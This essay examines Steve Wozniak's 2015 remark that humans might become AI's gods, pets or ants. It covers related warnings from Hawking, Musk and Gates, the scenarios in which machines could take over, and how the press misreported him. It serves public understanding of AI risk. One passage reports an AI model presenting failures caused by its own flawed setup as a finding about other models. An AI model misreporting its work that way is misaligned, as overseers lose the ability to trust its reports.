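# Steve Wozniak's 2015 interview asking whether humans will be AI's pets

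## Wozniak and the warnings about AI before March 2015

In March 2015 Steve Wozniak, the engineer who founded Apple with Steve Jobs, gave an interview to the *Australian Financial Review*, a business newspaper. He said computers would take over from humans, and he wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants. News outlets around the world repeated the remark, often alongside warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Three months later Wozniak said he had got over the fear, and his views have continued to change since. The quotations from the interview below are taken from other outlets' reports.

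Wozniak designed the Apple I, Apple's first computer, in 1976. The Apple II followed a year later with a keyboard, color graphics and a floppy disk drive, and Saxton, a speakers' bureau, credits it with helping to launch the personal computer industry. His degree, from Berkeley, is in electrical engineering and computer science, according to MSUToday, Michigan State University's news service, and he received the National Medal of Technology in 1985. By 2011 he was chief scientist at Fusion-io, a maker of flash storage. None of this is AI research, and he has never presented himself as an AI specialist. He has given thousands of talks, according to *Steve Wozniak*, Grand Valley State University's biography for its 2026 commencement. Most of what he said about AI before 2015 comes from these talks, often from the questions at the end, and survives only in the few sentences that reporters quoted.

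### Superintelligence and the singularity

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term. The definition does not require awareness, which matters here because Wozniak tended to treat awareness as the real test.

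The singularity is the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil's term for the point when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond prediction (the novelist Vernor Vinge had earlier used the word in much the same sense). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He reached these dates by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing power. Gates worried about superintelligence without adopting Kurzweil's dates, and spoke only of "a few decades". Wozniak relied on Kurzweil more directly, saying in the interview that recent progress had brought him round to Kurzweil's view. Entis, in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, summarized that view as machine intelligence passing human intelligence within the next few decades.

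### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke about AI several times in 2014. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recounts his remarks. In June he told the broadcaster CNBC that he liked to keep an eye on the field because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". By then he had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. On August 2, after recommending Bostrom's book on Twitter, he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

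Musk's best-known remarks came on October 24, while he was taking questions at a centenary conference of MIT's aeronautics department. He guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He then compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon. His worry was that developers would wrongly believe they could contain what they had built, though he did not explain there why containment would fail. He added that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what he had in mind.

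Hawking explained in more detail how AI could threaten humanity. His warning appeared on December 2, 2014, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He gave it in reply to a question about his new speech system, which Intel had built with help from the British company SwiftKey. Hawking had motor neurone disease, and the system helped him speak by learning how he thought and suggesting his next words. He said that such primitive AI had proved very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people. It would "take off on its own", he said, and improve its own design faster and faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up and "would be superseded". He concluded that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

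The argument depends on two assumptions, that a machine as capable as its designers could improve its own design and that it would do so faster than people evolve. If both are true, people lose the competition. What losing would be like is left open, since "superseded" could mean either extinction or comfortable retirement. The BBC also quoted a more cheerful view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time. Carpenter conceded that nobody could know whether a smarter machine would help people without limit, push them aside or destroy them. These possibilities are quite close to the choice of gods, pets and ants that Wozniak posed three months later.

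Hawking had made a related argument earlier in 2014, in an article for *The Independent* with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes the article's central distinction, that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". The four wrote that people were responding to AI as if a superior alien civilization had sent word that it would arrive in a few decades and humanity had replied that it would leave the lights on.

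Gates added his own warning on January 28, 2015, during a question session on Reddit. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered the session the same day. A user had asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Gates's answer, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* prints in full, did not address encryption. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well". A few decades later, he said, their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

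Gates's warning is the mildest of the three, and he did not explain how the harm would come about. In the same session he talked happily about Personal Agent, a Microsoft project meant to remember things for its users and direct their attention. He was also not speaking for Microsoft, his old company. The Week's *Bill Gates* noted that Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had said days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks.

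### The open letter of January 2015

Horvitz had also just signed an open letter about AI. The letter came out of a conference on the future of AI that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organization concerned with existential risks, held in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 4. Galef (2015) announced the letter on January 11 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. On January 15, Musk promised $10 million for research grants to put the letter into practice, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

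The letter, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much calmer than Hawking's or Musk's warnings. It describes huge potential benefits, including the conceivable end of disease and poverty. It recommends research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and does not discuss superintelligence or extinction. A signature is therefore weak evidence of alarm, since a person could sign the letter and still find Musk's talk of a demon absurd.

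Press coverage is unclear on whether Wozniak signed the letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a January 11 notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported over 70 signatories and named many of them, but not him. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, published after the count had passed 1,000, mentions Hawking, Musk and a co-founder of Skype. ITPro's *Wozniak*, a March 2015 story about the interview, mentions the letter and its famous signatories without connecting him to it. But in June, Silicon UK's *Apple Co-Founder Wozniak Predicts AI Will ‘Treat Humans As Pets’* (2015) reported that he had "famously co-signed" an open letter from the institute.

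Wozniak signed the letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), although the January stories left him out. The Future of Life Institute lists "Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple" among the prominent signatories, directly below Musk. *AI Magazine*, the journal of the main American association of AI researchers, printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, with Wozniak in the same position among the "earliest signatories".

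It is harder to establish when he signed. According to an editor's note in *AI Magazine*, the names are listed in the order of signing. If so, Wozniak was the 38th person to sign and was among the 70 or so signatories as of January 11. But the list starts mostly with AI researchers and laboratory founders, followed by entrepreneurs and then economists and philosophers, so it looks as if somebody sorted it. It would also be strange for reporters to mention Skype's co-founder but not Apple's if both had signed. Wozniak had signed by June 2015, possibly in January, but it is unclear whether he did so before the interview.

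A second letter has added to the confusion. In July 2015 Wozniak signed an appeal from the same institute opposing autonomous weapons. It warned that a military AI arms race "would not be beneficial for humanity", as Fortune (2015) reported. eTeknix's *Wozniak, Hawking, and Musk Warn Military Against Using Artificial Intelligence* conflates the two letters, attaching the January letter's title and text to a plea about the military.

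### Wozniak's own statements, 2011 to 2014

Wozniak had been talking about machines overtaking people well before Hawking, Musk and Gates made it a news story. On May 6, 2011, he spoke to graduates at Michigan State University, which gave him an honorary doctorate. Van Camp's *Computers will soon make us irrelevant, Wozniak warns MSU graduates* is the fullest report of the speech; TechRadar's *Computers are 'a new species', says Woz* repeats it and adds no independent evidence. Wozniak told the graduates, "We've created a new species; no question," and "The androids are winning!" He argued that each time people invent a computer to do something else, it takes over one of their tasks and they become "less relevant".

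Wozniak thought a computer could hardly make art if it could not sense what a human senses, "like the wind on a beach". But computers had already acquired hearing, sight, touch and a sense of motion. He expected AI to become something like a friend who knows which jokes a person likes and adjusts to how slowly that person is talking. Van Camp found the tone upbeat but the message a little troubled, and suspected that any creator would have mixed feelings.

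Wozniak made the pet comparison four weeks later. On Friday, June 3, he addressed more than 2,000 business people at a congress on Australia's Gold Coast, according to Neowin's *Wozniak*. "We're already creating the superior beings," he said, and people were going to become "the pets, the dogs of the house". The Escapist's *Robot Uprising Imminent, Somewhat Pleasant, Claims Apple Co-Founder* attributes the words to an interview with the Australian Associated Press. O'Donnell (2011), a web developer in the audience, recalled in *zen10 Attends The First Inaugural Business Congress 2011* that the keynote was a familiar account of Wozniak's early life. By O'Donnell's account, the ideas about AI and the singularity came as a surprise in the question session and then drew press attention. Wozniak may well have made the comparison both at the congress and in the interview.

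Wozniak described "my comment about the machines winning the war", which 9to5Mac took as a reference to the Michigan speech, as "partly a joke". But he was also making a serious claim about dependence. He said people had "accidentally already put so much in place" that they could not get rid of, and that once machines did the high-level thinking "you can never turn them off". On this view, machines would not have to seize anything, because their owners could no longer manage without them. He expected the result to be comfortable, saying "We're just going to have the easy life."

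Reporters disagreed about whether this was good news. The Escapist congratulated him on his optimism, Neowin mentioned the Terminator films and called it a rant, and Oneindia ran the headline *Machines to dominate humans in near future* (2011).

Wozniak's comparison of people to pets was by then about 150 years old. On June 13, 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that applied the new theory of evolution to machines, from the lever and the pulley onward. Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants and that people were "creating our own successors". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of such ideas, quotes his prediction that people will end up being to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". The Marginalian (2022) gives the same wording and explains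 the bargain behind it, in which people maintain and feed the machines.

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a treatise against machines also complains that many people "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future" because they think humans would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals. On the Gold Coast, Wozniak cheerfully took the view that the treatise attacks. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, may be a more recent precedent. Quotation collections credit him with saying in a 1987 interview with the magazine *Omni* that people would one day be to robots what dogs are to humans. The remark fits other accounts of his outlook, but its exact wording is unconfirmed.

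Wozniak's forecasts varied after 2011. In July 2012 he joked at a web conference at the Wharton School that robots would not be capable of world domination for at least another 40 years, McDonnell reported in the school's magazine. Early in 2013, The Next Web's *Wozniak on emerging technologies* quoted a talk at Georgia Tech in which he listed "computers approaching consciousness" among coming technologies and called it "a lot further off" than self-driving cars. He said he used to think it would never happen, because nobody knows how the brain works and it works so differently from a computer. Now he thought computers would work out how to do it themselves, and that this was "not too far off".

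A year later, at the Apps World conference in San Francisco in February 2014, Wozniak returned to his old objection: "We don't understand the brain. How do we make a conscious computer?" MacDailyNews carried the quotation from a report by Paul Krill of *InfoWorld*. The objection holds only if engineers must understand a thing before they can build it, an assumption he had dropped at Georgia Tech. It also does not refute Hawking's argument, since a machine could redesign itself and outpace people without being conscious. Wozniak still looked forward to companion computers that would help people through the day and be more human than the ones they had, though perhaps not conscious.

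## What Wozniak said in the interview, and whether the argument holds

Most of the interview was about Apple. Quartz dates it to March 23, 2015, although that may be when the *Australian Financial Review* published it, not when the conversation took place. Wozniak spoke from his home in the United States, according to Cult of Mac's *Woz*, and had recently become a permanent resident of Australia. Max Tegmark (2015) linked to the article a day later in *Wozniak concerned about AI*. The link text lists the article's subjects in order: the Apple Watch, electric cars and the "surpassing of humanity".

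The Apple Watch was due on sale on April 24. Wozniak told the newspaper that people who bought the most expensive versions would be buying prestige, as with a Rolex, since "only the band" separated a $10,000 watch from a $17,000 one. Fox Business' *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know* reports that he had tried other companies' watches and found none worth wearing once the novelty wore off. He planned to buy the cheapest Apple model. He was more enthusiastic about Apple's rumored car, because a company of Apple's size needs very large new markets to keep growing, and he thought electric and self-driving cars were "perfect territory" for it. SiliconANGLE's *Wozniak talks about Apple’s rumored electric car project and the Apple Watch* (2015) covered the interview without mentioning AI.

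Other outlets quoted roughly a dozen sentences of Wozniak's remarks on AI, and nothing suggests that he had prepared them. It is a little unfair to analyze them step by step like a worked-out thesis. But newspapers repeated them as a forecast, and parts of the argument are better than they first appear.

### From Kurzweil to "the slow humans"

VentureBeat and Tegmark both report that Wozniak had long dismissed Kurzweil's predictions. He does not seem to have named the recent advances that changed his mind. The change was less sudden than it sounds, because he had gone back and forth on the question since 2011. Lawrence McQuillan writes in *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak on Humans Becoming Gods, Pets, or Ants* that by the time of the interview, Wozniak expected computers to mimic human consciousness.

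Wozniak said, "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question." He agreed with Hawking and Musk that the future was "scary and very bad for people". Trusted Reviews' *Apple’s Steve Wozniak* reports that he thought AI could surpass human intellect in 30 years. That would be 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, so Wozniak may have adopted it from him.

Wozniak reasoned in a single sentence that if people build devices to take care of everything for them, "eventually they'll think faster than us" and "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently". Hawking had feared a machine that would redesign itself. In Wozniak's version, people bring about the change by gradually handing over their work for convenience, and the machines only have to get faster.

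In a sentence about running companies, "get rid of" most naturally means dismissing staff, but it could also mean killing people, and what he said next does not make clear which he meant.

### Gods, pets and ants

Wozniak then asked whether people would be "the gods", "the family pets" or "ants that get stepped on". Each describes a relation of power between people and machines. If people are gods, they decide what the work is for and the machines do it. If they are pets, the machines keep them. A dog with a good owner gets food, shelter and affection, but it has no say in where the household lives or whether it will have puppies. If people are ants, the machines disregard them. Someone who lays a patio over an ants' nest usually has nothing against ants but would not move the patio for their sake.

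So the worst of these outcomes requires no hostility. People have lost control in both the pet case and the ant case, and the difference is whether the machines care about them. The pet comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a pet's comfort depends on its owner's continued goodwill.

Wozniak asked whether people will be gods, which fits badly with his earlier claim that computers are going to take over, "no question". If they do, people will not be in charge, and so will not be gods. Perhaps he meant "gods" more loosely, as the makers whom the machines would keep serving.

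Wozniak did not choose between the possibilities, saying "I don't know about that." McQuillan omits those words and puts the question directly after the prediction about slow humans, which makes Wozniak sound surer than he was. On the Gold Coast in 2011, Wozniak had said without qualification that people would be pets and would have an easy life. In the interview, this was one of several possibilities, including a much worse one.

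He then said that, now that he imagined smart machines might one day treat him as a pet, "I'm going to treat my own pet dog really nice." The joke contains a moral idea, that anyone who hopes for kindness from a stronger party ought to show some to a weaker one. But being good to his dog would not protect him, since a machine would have no reason to repay him for it unless machines learned how to treat weaker creatures by watching people.

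### Speed and intelligence

A pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone alive, but it cannot run a company. Extra speed helps with some problems, such as chess, where a program on a faster computer can look further ahead and will play better. But a faster chip will not enable a program to draft a contract if it cannot draft one at all.

Speed matters a great deal once a machine can do what a person does. A mind that worked like a human one but a thousand times faster would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* counts such a mind as superintelligent for its speed alone. Wozniak's "think faster than us" therefore contains two predictions, that machines will think as well as people and that they will do it faster. The growth of computing power is good evidence for the greater speed, but weaker evidence that machines will think as well as people,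 which is the claim he needed to argue for.

A fast thinker also has to wait for results. *CEO-Bench*, a test published in June 2026, has an agent (an AI program that acts on its own over many steps) run a simulated startup for 500 days, with 34 software tools and a company database. In the simulation, revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and the agent's mistakes show up later as lost customers and a damaged reputation. An agent that made every decision in a microsecond would still have to wait to find out whether its customers were leaving. Companies do save time by deciding faster, but much of their delay comes from things other than thinking.

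### Who gets rid of whom

Wozniak says the devices will get rid of people. In a company, owners, directors and managers have the authority to do that. Even if the devices are capable as well as fast, efficiency alone does not explain how that authority would pass to them.

Owners could well replace their staff with machines to save money. A company that kept people approving every decision would be slower and might lose business to one that did not, until most companies employed few people. This could happen even if nobody wanted the overall result and the machines had no desires. The prospect is serious, but it differs from rule by machines because the owners would still be in charge. In Wozniak's terms, they would be the gods. William Donelson, a reader commenting under Cult of Mac's report, argued more bluntly that the super-rich would own most of the robots and use them to control everyone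 else.

A machine that runs a company efficiently for its shareholders has no reason to remove them, because it is working for their benefit. To remove the owners too, it would need some other goal, either one it developed or one its makers specified badly, that made people a cost or an obstacle. It would also have to be in a position where nobody could stop it. Wozniak's remarks don't cover the machines' goals or any means of keeping control of them. Without knowing the goals, we can't tell whether machines would treat people like pets or like ants, because how people treat dogs and ants depends on what people want.

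His 2011 remark that people could never turn off machines they depended on fills part of the gap, and together with the interview it makes a better argument than either does alone. In the combined argument, competition pushes owners to hand over more and more decisions, and they gradually stop understanding how their companies work. Eventually they still have the legal power to intervene but cannot use it without ruining themselves. This leaves open what the machines would do with their position, but it explains how people could lose control without a fight.

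### AI at work in 2026

Some researchers are trying to build the company that Wozniak feared. *MiniCorp* (2026) starts from the idea that the last step toward general AI for business is "a company that runs itself". It simulates an online retailer in which agents observe events, discuss their options and make the strategic decisions. The agents coordinated across their different roles and adapted to the market's response. When given explicit long-term strategic guidance, they also kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns. The role of that guidance bears on the question of who sets the goals. These results come from a simulation, and real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones.

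The models do less well on real work, although they are improving quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on the group's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Hong and colleagues still counted every task as failed, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

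In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a budget of tokens, the chunks of text that such models read and write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, although its own setup had caused them. This was an error of judgment that greater speed would not have prevented. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

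*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none of them met the employee standard either. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Wozniak's first step would look roughly like this in an office, with people handing over a task once the machine is good enough at it and nobody thinking of it as a takeover.

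The results for freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete paid online projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the systems could use up to 24 hours of computing time and more than 30 professional programs on each project, and a second agent criticized the first agent's work as a demanding client would, so that the first could revise it.

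On this evidence, a company that got rid of its slow humans in 2026 would produce worse work. But Wozniak was talking about a 30-year period, and a sixfold rise in nine months is a poor basis for confidence about the remaining 19 years.

### Moore's law as a brake

Trusted Reviews reports that Wozniak saw only one hope of avoiding a takeover by computers, which was that Moore's law would come to an end. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its calculating, doubles about every two years. If that growth ended, computers might stop improving before they overtook people. Quartz explains that an end is expected because a transistor can hardly be smaller than an atom.

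McQuillan mentions predictions that transistors would reach that size by 2020, which was much too early. The most advanced chips on sale in 2015 came from a "14-nanometer" manufacturing process, and a silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometers across, or 70 times smaller. (The name of the process is only a rough guide to the real dimensions.) If the area of a transistor halves every two years, its width shrinks by a factor of about 1.41 in that time, so a 70-fold reduction takes about 25 years. Heat, cost and leaking current cause trouble long before then, however, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks judged in *The End of Moore's Law* that the law was over for silicon after fifty years.

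Wozniak thought quantum computing might remove the only obstacle to a future he had called very bad for people. Quantum computers replace ordinary bits, which are either 0 or 1, with qubits, which can combine 0 and 1 in varying proportions and can be linked to one another. Wozniak was unimpressed by the results so far and said that researchers had "nothing to show that's really usable". Yet he hoped the technology would come and thought people should pursue it for the sake of scientific exploration, even though "we just may have created the species that is above us". This hope may be inconsistent with his warning, or he may have been more curious than afraid.

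Wozniak probably didn't need to worry about quantum computers in particular. The Simons Foundation's *A Quantum Continuation for Moore's Law?* (2020) explains that they speed up certain calculations. The best-known example is factoring large numbers, for which the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method exponentially faster than any known conventional one. But being much faster at factoring doesn't make a computer faster in general, and it doesn't continue Moore's law the way doubling the number of transistors on a chip does.

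Moore's law is a weak brake on AI because AI computing power can grow faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Under Moore's law, that number doubles every two years, which means it grows about 1.41-fold a year. The 15 doublings between 2015 and 2045 would multiply it by 2^15, or about 33,000. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 33,000-fold in a little over 11 years.

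Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on one chip, while the estimate of 2.5-fold growth covers the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide in a quarter. Manufacturers can double that total by selling twice as many chips, without improving them. AI work suits this kind of growth because it divides into many small calculations that separate chips can carry out in parallel. Even if transistors had stopped shrinking, buyers could still have bought more chips.

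An earlier Epoch AI study found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers was also growing 2.5-fold a year. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter report on the study, gives the growth in the number of chips as 1.6-fold a year. That implies the performance of each chip grew about 1.56-fold a year, so the extra chips accounted for around half of the growth. Their share can be larger. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, finds that the number of chips rose by about 65%. The improvement per chip was therefore only about 21%.

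Design also affects how much AI work hardware can do. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting transistors, or even calculations per second, can therefore understate the growth in how much AI work hardware can do.

This kind of growth has its own limits. It was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year, and may have slowed further since 2024, although Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the further slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Money is also a limit. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the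 third quarter of that year. This limit differs from the one Wozniak had in mind, the end of Moore's law, because people decide how much to spend on chips. He treated the end of Moore's law as the only way out and overlooked the possibility that people might choose to build less, or that governments might make them, as Musk had suggested.

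## How the press reported the interview beside Hawking, Musk and Gates

Reports of the interview began to appear on March 23, 2015. Entis wrote in *Entrepreneur* that day that "the robot apocalypse is brewing". By March 24, the Brazilian newspaper O Globo (2015) had covered the story, as had Sophos' computer security blog in *Will artificial intelligence keep humans as pets* (2015). The video game site GameSpot covered it in *"The Future Is Scary and Very Bad for People," Apple Co-Founder Says*. NBC News used the headline "Will AI Turn Us Into 'Family Pets'?", which Siegel (2015) shared in *Apple Co-Founder* on the robotics site Robohub on April 1.

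Most of the reports were short, and they chose differently from the same dozen or so sentences.

| Report | Gods, pets and ants | His dog | Moore's law | Others named as worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entis | yes | no | no | Musk, Gates, Hawking |
| Quartz | yes | yes | yes | "prominent scientists" |
| O Globo | mistranslated | yes | yes | Musk, Gates, Hawking |
| GameSpot | yes | yes | no | Hawking, Musk, Gates |
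| Cult of Mac | yes | yes | no | Gates, Hawking, Musk |
| Trusted Reviews | yes | yes | yes | Hawking, Musk |
| ITPro | no | yes | no | Hawking, Musk |
| Sophos | no | yes | yes | Musk, Hawking |
| SiliconANGLE | no | no | no | nobody |

Press reports repeated Wozniak's remark about a pet dog most often. They mentioned Moore's law much less, although he thought only its end might prevent an AI takeover, so many readers saw his warning without learning how he thought the takeover might be avoided.

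Quartz was the exception and gave about half of its story to the physical limit on chips. It closed with a joke that robots could still move their brains to the cloud, "in which case, we should continue to be worried". That is a good objection to Wozniak, because a cloud can grow by adding chips. Quartz was less reliable on quantum computing, which it said scientists would need once transistors were smaller than an atom. Quantum computers are not made by shrinking transistors, and many of their qubits are circuits far larger than an atom.

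VentureBeat covered the watch and the car first, apparently following the order of the interview. Its reporter admitted that all of Wozniak's statements could be made to look sensational, "as in my headline, sorry!", and called what he had actually said "very smart indeed". The section on AI came next, under the heading "We'll make great pets".

### Misquotation and mistranslation

Wozniak did say that computers would take over, "no question", and headlines that repeated this were fair. But he left open how people would live afterwards, and some reports were more definite. VentureBeat wrote that he thought humans "might eventually be made into pets", which keeps a "might" but omits the other possibilities he raised, gods and ants. TVWeek's *Steve Wozniak on Humanity’s Grim Outlook* (2015), compiled from VentureBeat and another site, Science Recorder, went further. According to its headline,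 computers will "Get Rid of Humans" or make them pets.

Wozniak's phrase was "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently", which may have referred to dismissing staff. Without the word "slow" and the mention of companies, it reads as a statement about extermination. Cult of Mac's paraphrase, that computers would "wipe us out", also left out both details.

Other changes were smaller. Quartz wrote that Wozniak would "play nice with his gadgets", when he had promised to be nice to his dog. Trusted Reviews had him "planning for the worst", but the worst of his three possibilities was that humans would be ants, not pets. TVWeek called him a recent convert after years of "downplaying fears" about technology, but he had dismissed Kurzweil's predictions, not the fears, and had been telling audiences since 2011 that the machines were winning. Tegmark understated Wozniak's view, writing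 that recent progress had caused him "to start considering this possibility", when Wozniak had said "no question".

The oddest change is in O Globo, which otherwise has one of the fullest accounts. Its version of Wozniak's question begins "Eles serão deuses?", meaning "Will they be gods?", and then asks whether *we* will be pets or ants. Wozniak had said "we" all three times, giving people one good outcome, one comfortable one and one terrible one. The translation removes the good one by making the machines the gods. This is unlikely to be a mistake, since Portuguese verbs change with the person and the translator also wrote out the pronoun, which Portuguese usually omits. Perhaps the translator thought that, if computers are certain to take over, it makes more sense to ask whether they will be gods than whether people will. O Globo also describes Kurzweil as *warning* about the speed of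 technology, though he looks forward to the singularity.

ITPro reported that Wozniak thinks AI will "eradicate creativity" and that researchers "should not strive for such an automated way". None of the other reports in the table contains either opinion, and ITPro does not quote him expressing them. The second is hard to reconcile with his hope that scientists would pursue quantum computing even though he expected it to help the machines. Wozniak does not sound as if he is telling researchers to stop, though someone could consistently favor quantum research and oppose automated companies.

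### Musk's Labrador

Musk had compared people to pets only a day earlier, in *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, an episode of astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast StarTalk released on Sunday, March 22. Tyson had recorded the conversation at SpaceX's headquarters. Musk described a superintelligence that could reprogram itself around the clock on millions of computers. "That's all she wrote," he said, and people would be "like a pet Labrador if we're lucky".

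For Musk, being a pet was the lucky outcome. Unlike Wozniak, he also said what it would depend on. He called a machine's utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes and so decide what to aim for, "of stupendous importance". Even a kind-sounding aim could go wrong. A machine told to maximize human happiness might kill everyone who was unhappy, or capture people and inject them with dopamine and serotonin because it had concluded that these chemicals cause happiness.

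The press also altered Musk's Labrador remark. Motherboard's *Elon Musk on Superintelligent Robots* presents it as his answer when Tyson asked whether machines would domesticate people. In StarTalk's transcript, Musk brings up the Labrador himself, and the talk of domestication follows. TweakTown printed "we won't be like a pet Labrador if we're lucky", which makes being a pet the outcome to avoid. By June, Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, had left out any mention of luck and reported a warning that robots "will use humans as pets".

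Sophos guessed that Wozniak's remark was "probably a nod" to Musk's, but the timing makes this unlikely. StarTalk's announcement, *Sunday* (Simons, 2015), gives the release time as 7 p.m. Eastern on March 22, which was 10 a.m. on March 23 in Sydney. The *Australian Financial Review*'s article is dated March 23, so Wozniak would have had to hear Musk on the podcast and give the interview within hours. He already had the idea in 2011, when he told Australians that they would be "the dogs of the house".

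### How three names became four

The press was already grouping Hawking, Musk and Gates together when Wozniak joined them. In January, The Register (2015) had singled out Hawking, Musk and the physicist Frank Wilczek from the many signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Gates voiced his concern at the end of that month. By March 21, two days before the first reports of the interview, Simons had described "Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk" as three people who shared a concern and whom nobody could call technologically illiterate.

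In the quotations from the interview, Wozniak says he agrees with "people including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk" and does not mention Gates. Entis, GameSpot, O Globo and Cult of Mac added Gates. Cult of Mac wrote that all three had been warning of the dangers "for years", although Gates's warning was less than two months old.

The press seems to have chosen whom to list by how famous they were. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, published in January, quotes Clive Sinclair, who invented the Spectrum home computer and was about the closest British equivalent to Wozniak. Sinclair thought it would be very difficult for people to survive once machines rivaled human intelligence, and called this "just an inevitability". His claim was stronger than any made by Wozniak, Hawking, Musk or Gates, but the later lists leave him out.

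The four men listed together differed in their expertise, which ranged from physics to hardware design, and in their views on AI. Hawking feared a machine that redesigned itself, Wozniak feared that people would hand over their work, and Gates gave no mechanism. Musk wanted regulation and had paid for research, Gates spoke of managing the early stages well, and Wozniak proposed nothing. Musk also told Tyson that he was "quite optimistic about the future" and named Hawking among the people who were much more pessimistic than he was.

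Coverage soon omitted these differences. Science Friday's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the page for an American radio program broadcast on April 10, said that Musk, Gates and Wozniak had "named artificial intelligence as one of humanity’s biggest existential risks". That is close to Musk's wording from the previous October. Gates had said he agreed with Musk, but Wozniak had talked about pets and ants. An existential risk usually means a risk of extinction. Bostrom's definition also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a future as pets might count, but Wozniak did not put it that way. In October 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research center, repeated the sentence word for word.

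*Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's introduction for the general public, names all four men to help explain the recent interest in AI safety. Just before that, it gives a fuller version of Wozniak's ant comparison, in which a hydroelectric project floods an anthill. The page uses the comparison to explain, in an argument that doesn't depend on famous supporters, that the danger comes from a machine that is very good at pursuing goals that differ from ours.

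Skeptics used the list too. Hackaday's *Kids Don't Try This at Home Robot Destroys Mankind* (2016) named the same four and granted that they must all be cleverer than the writer, who was still baffled by them.

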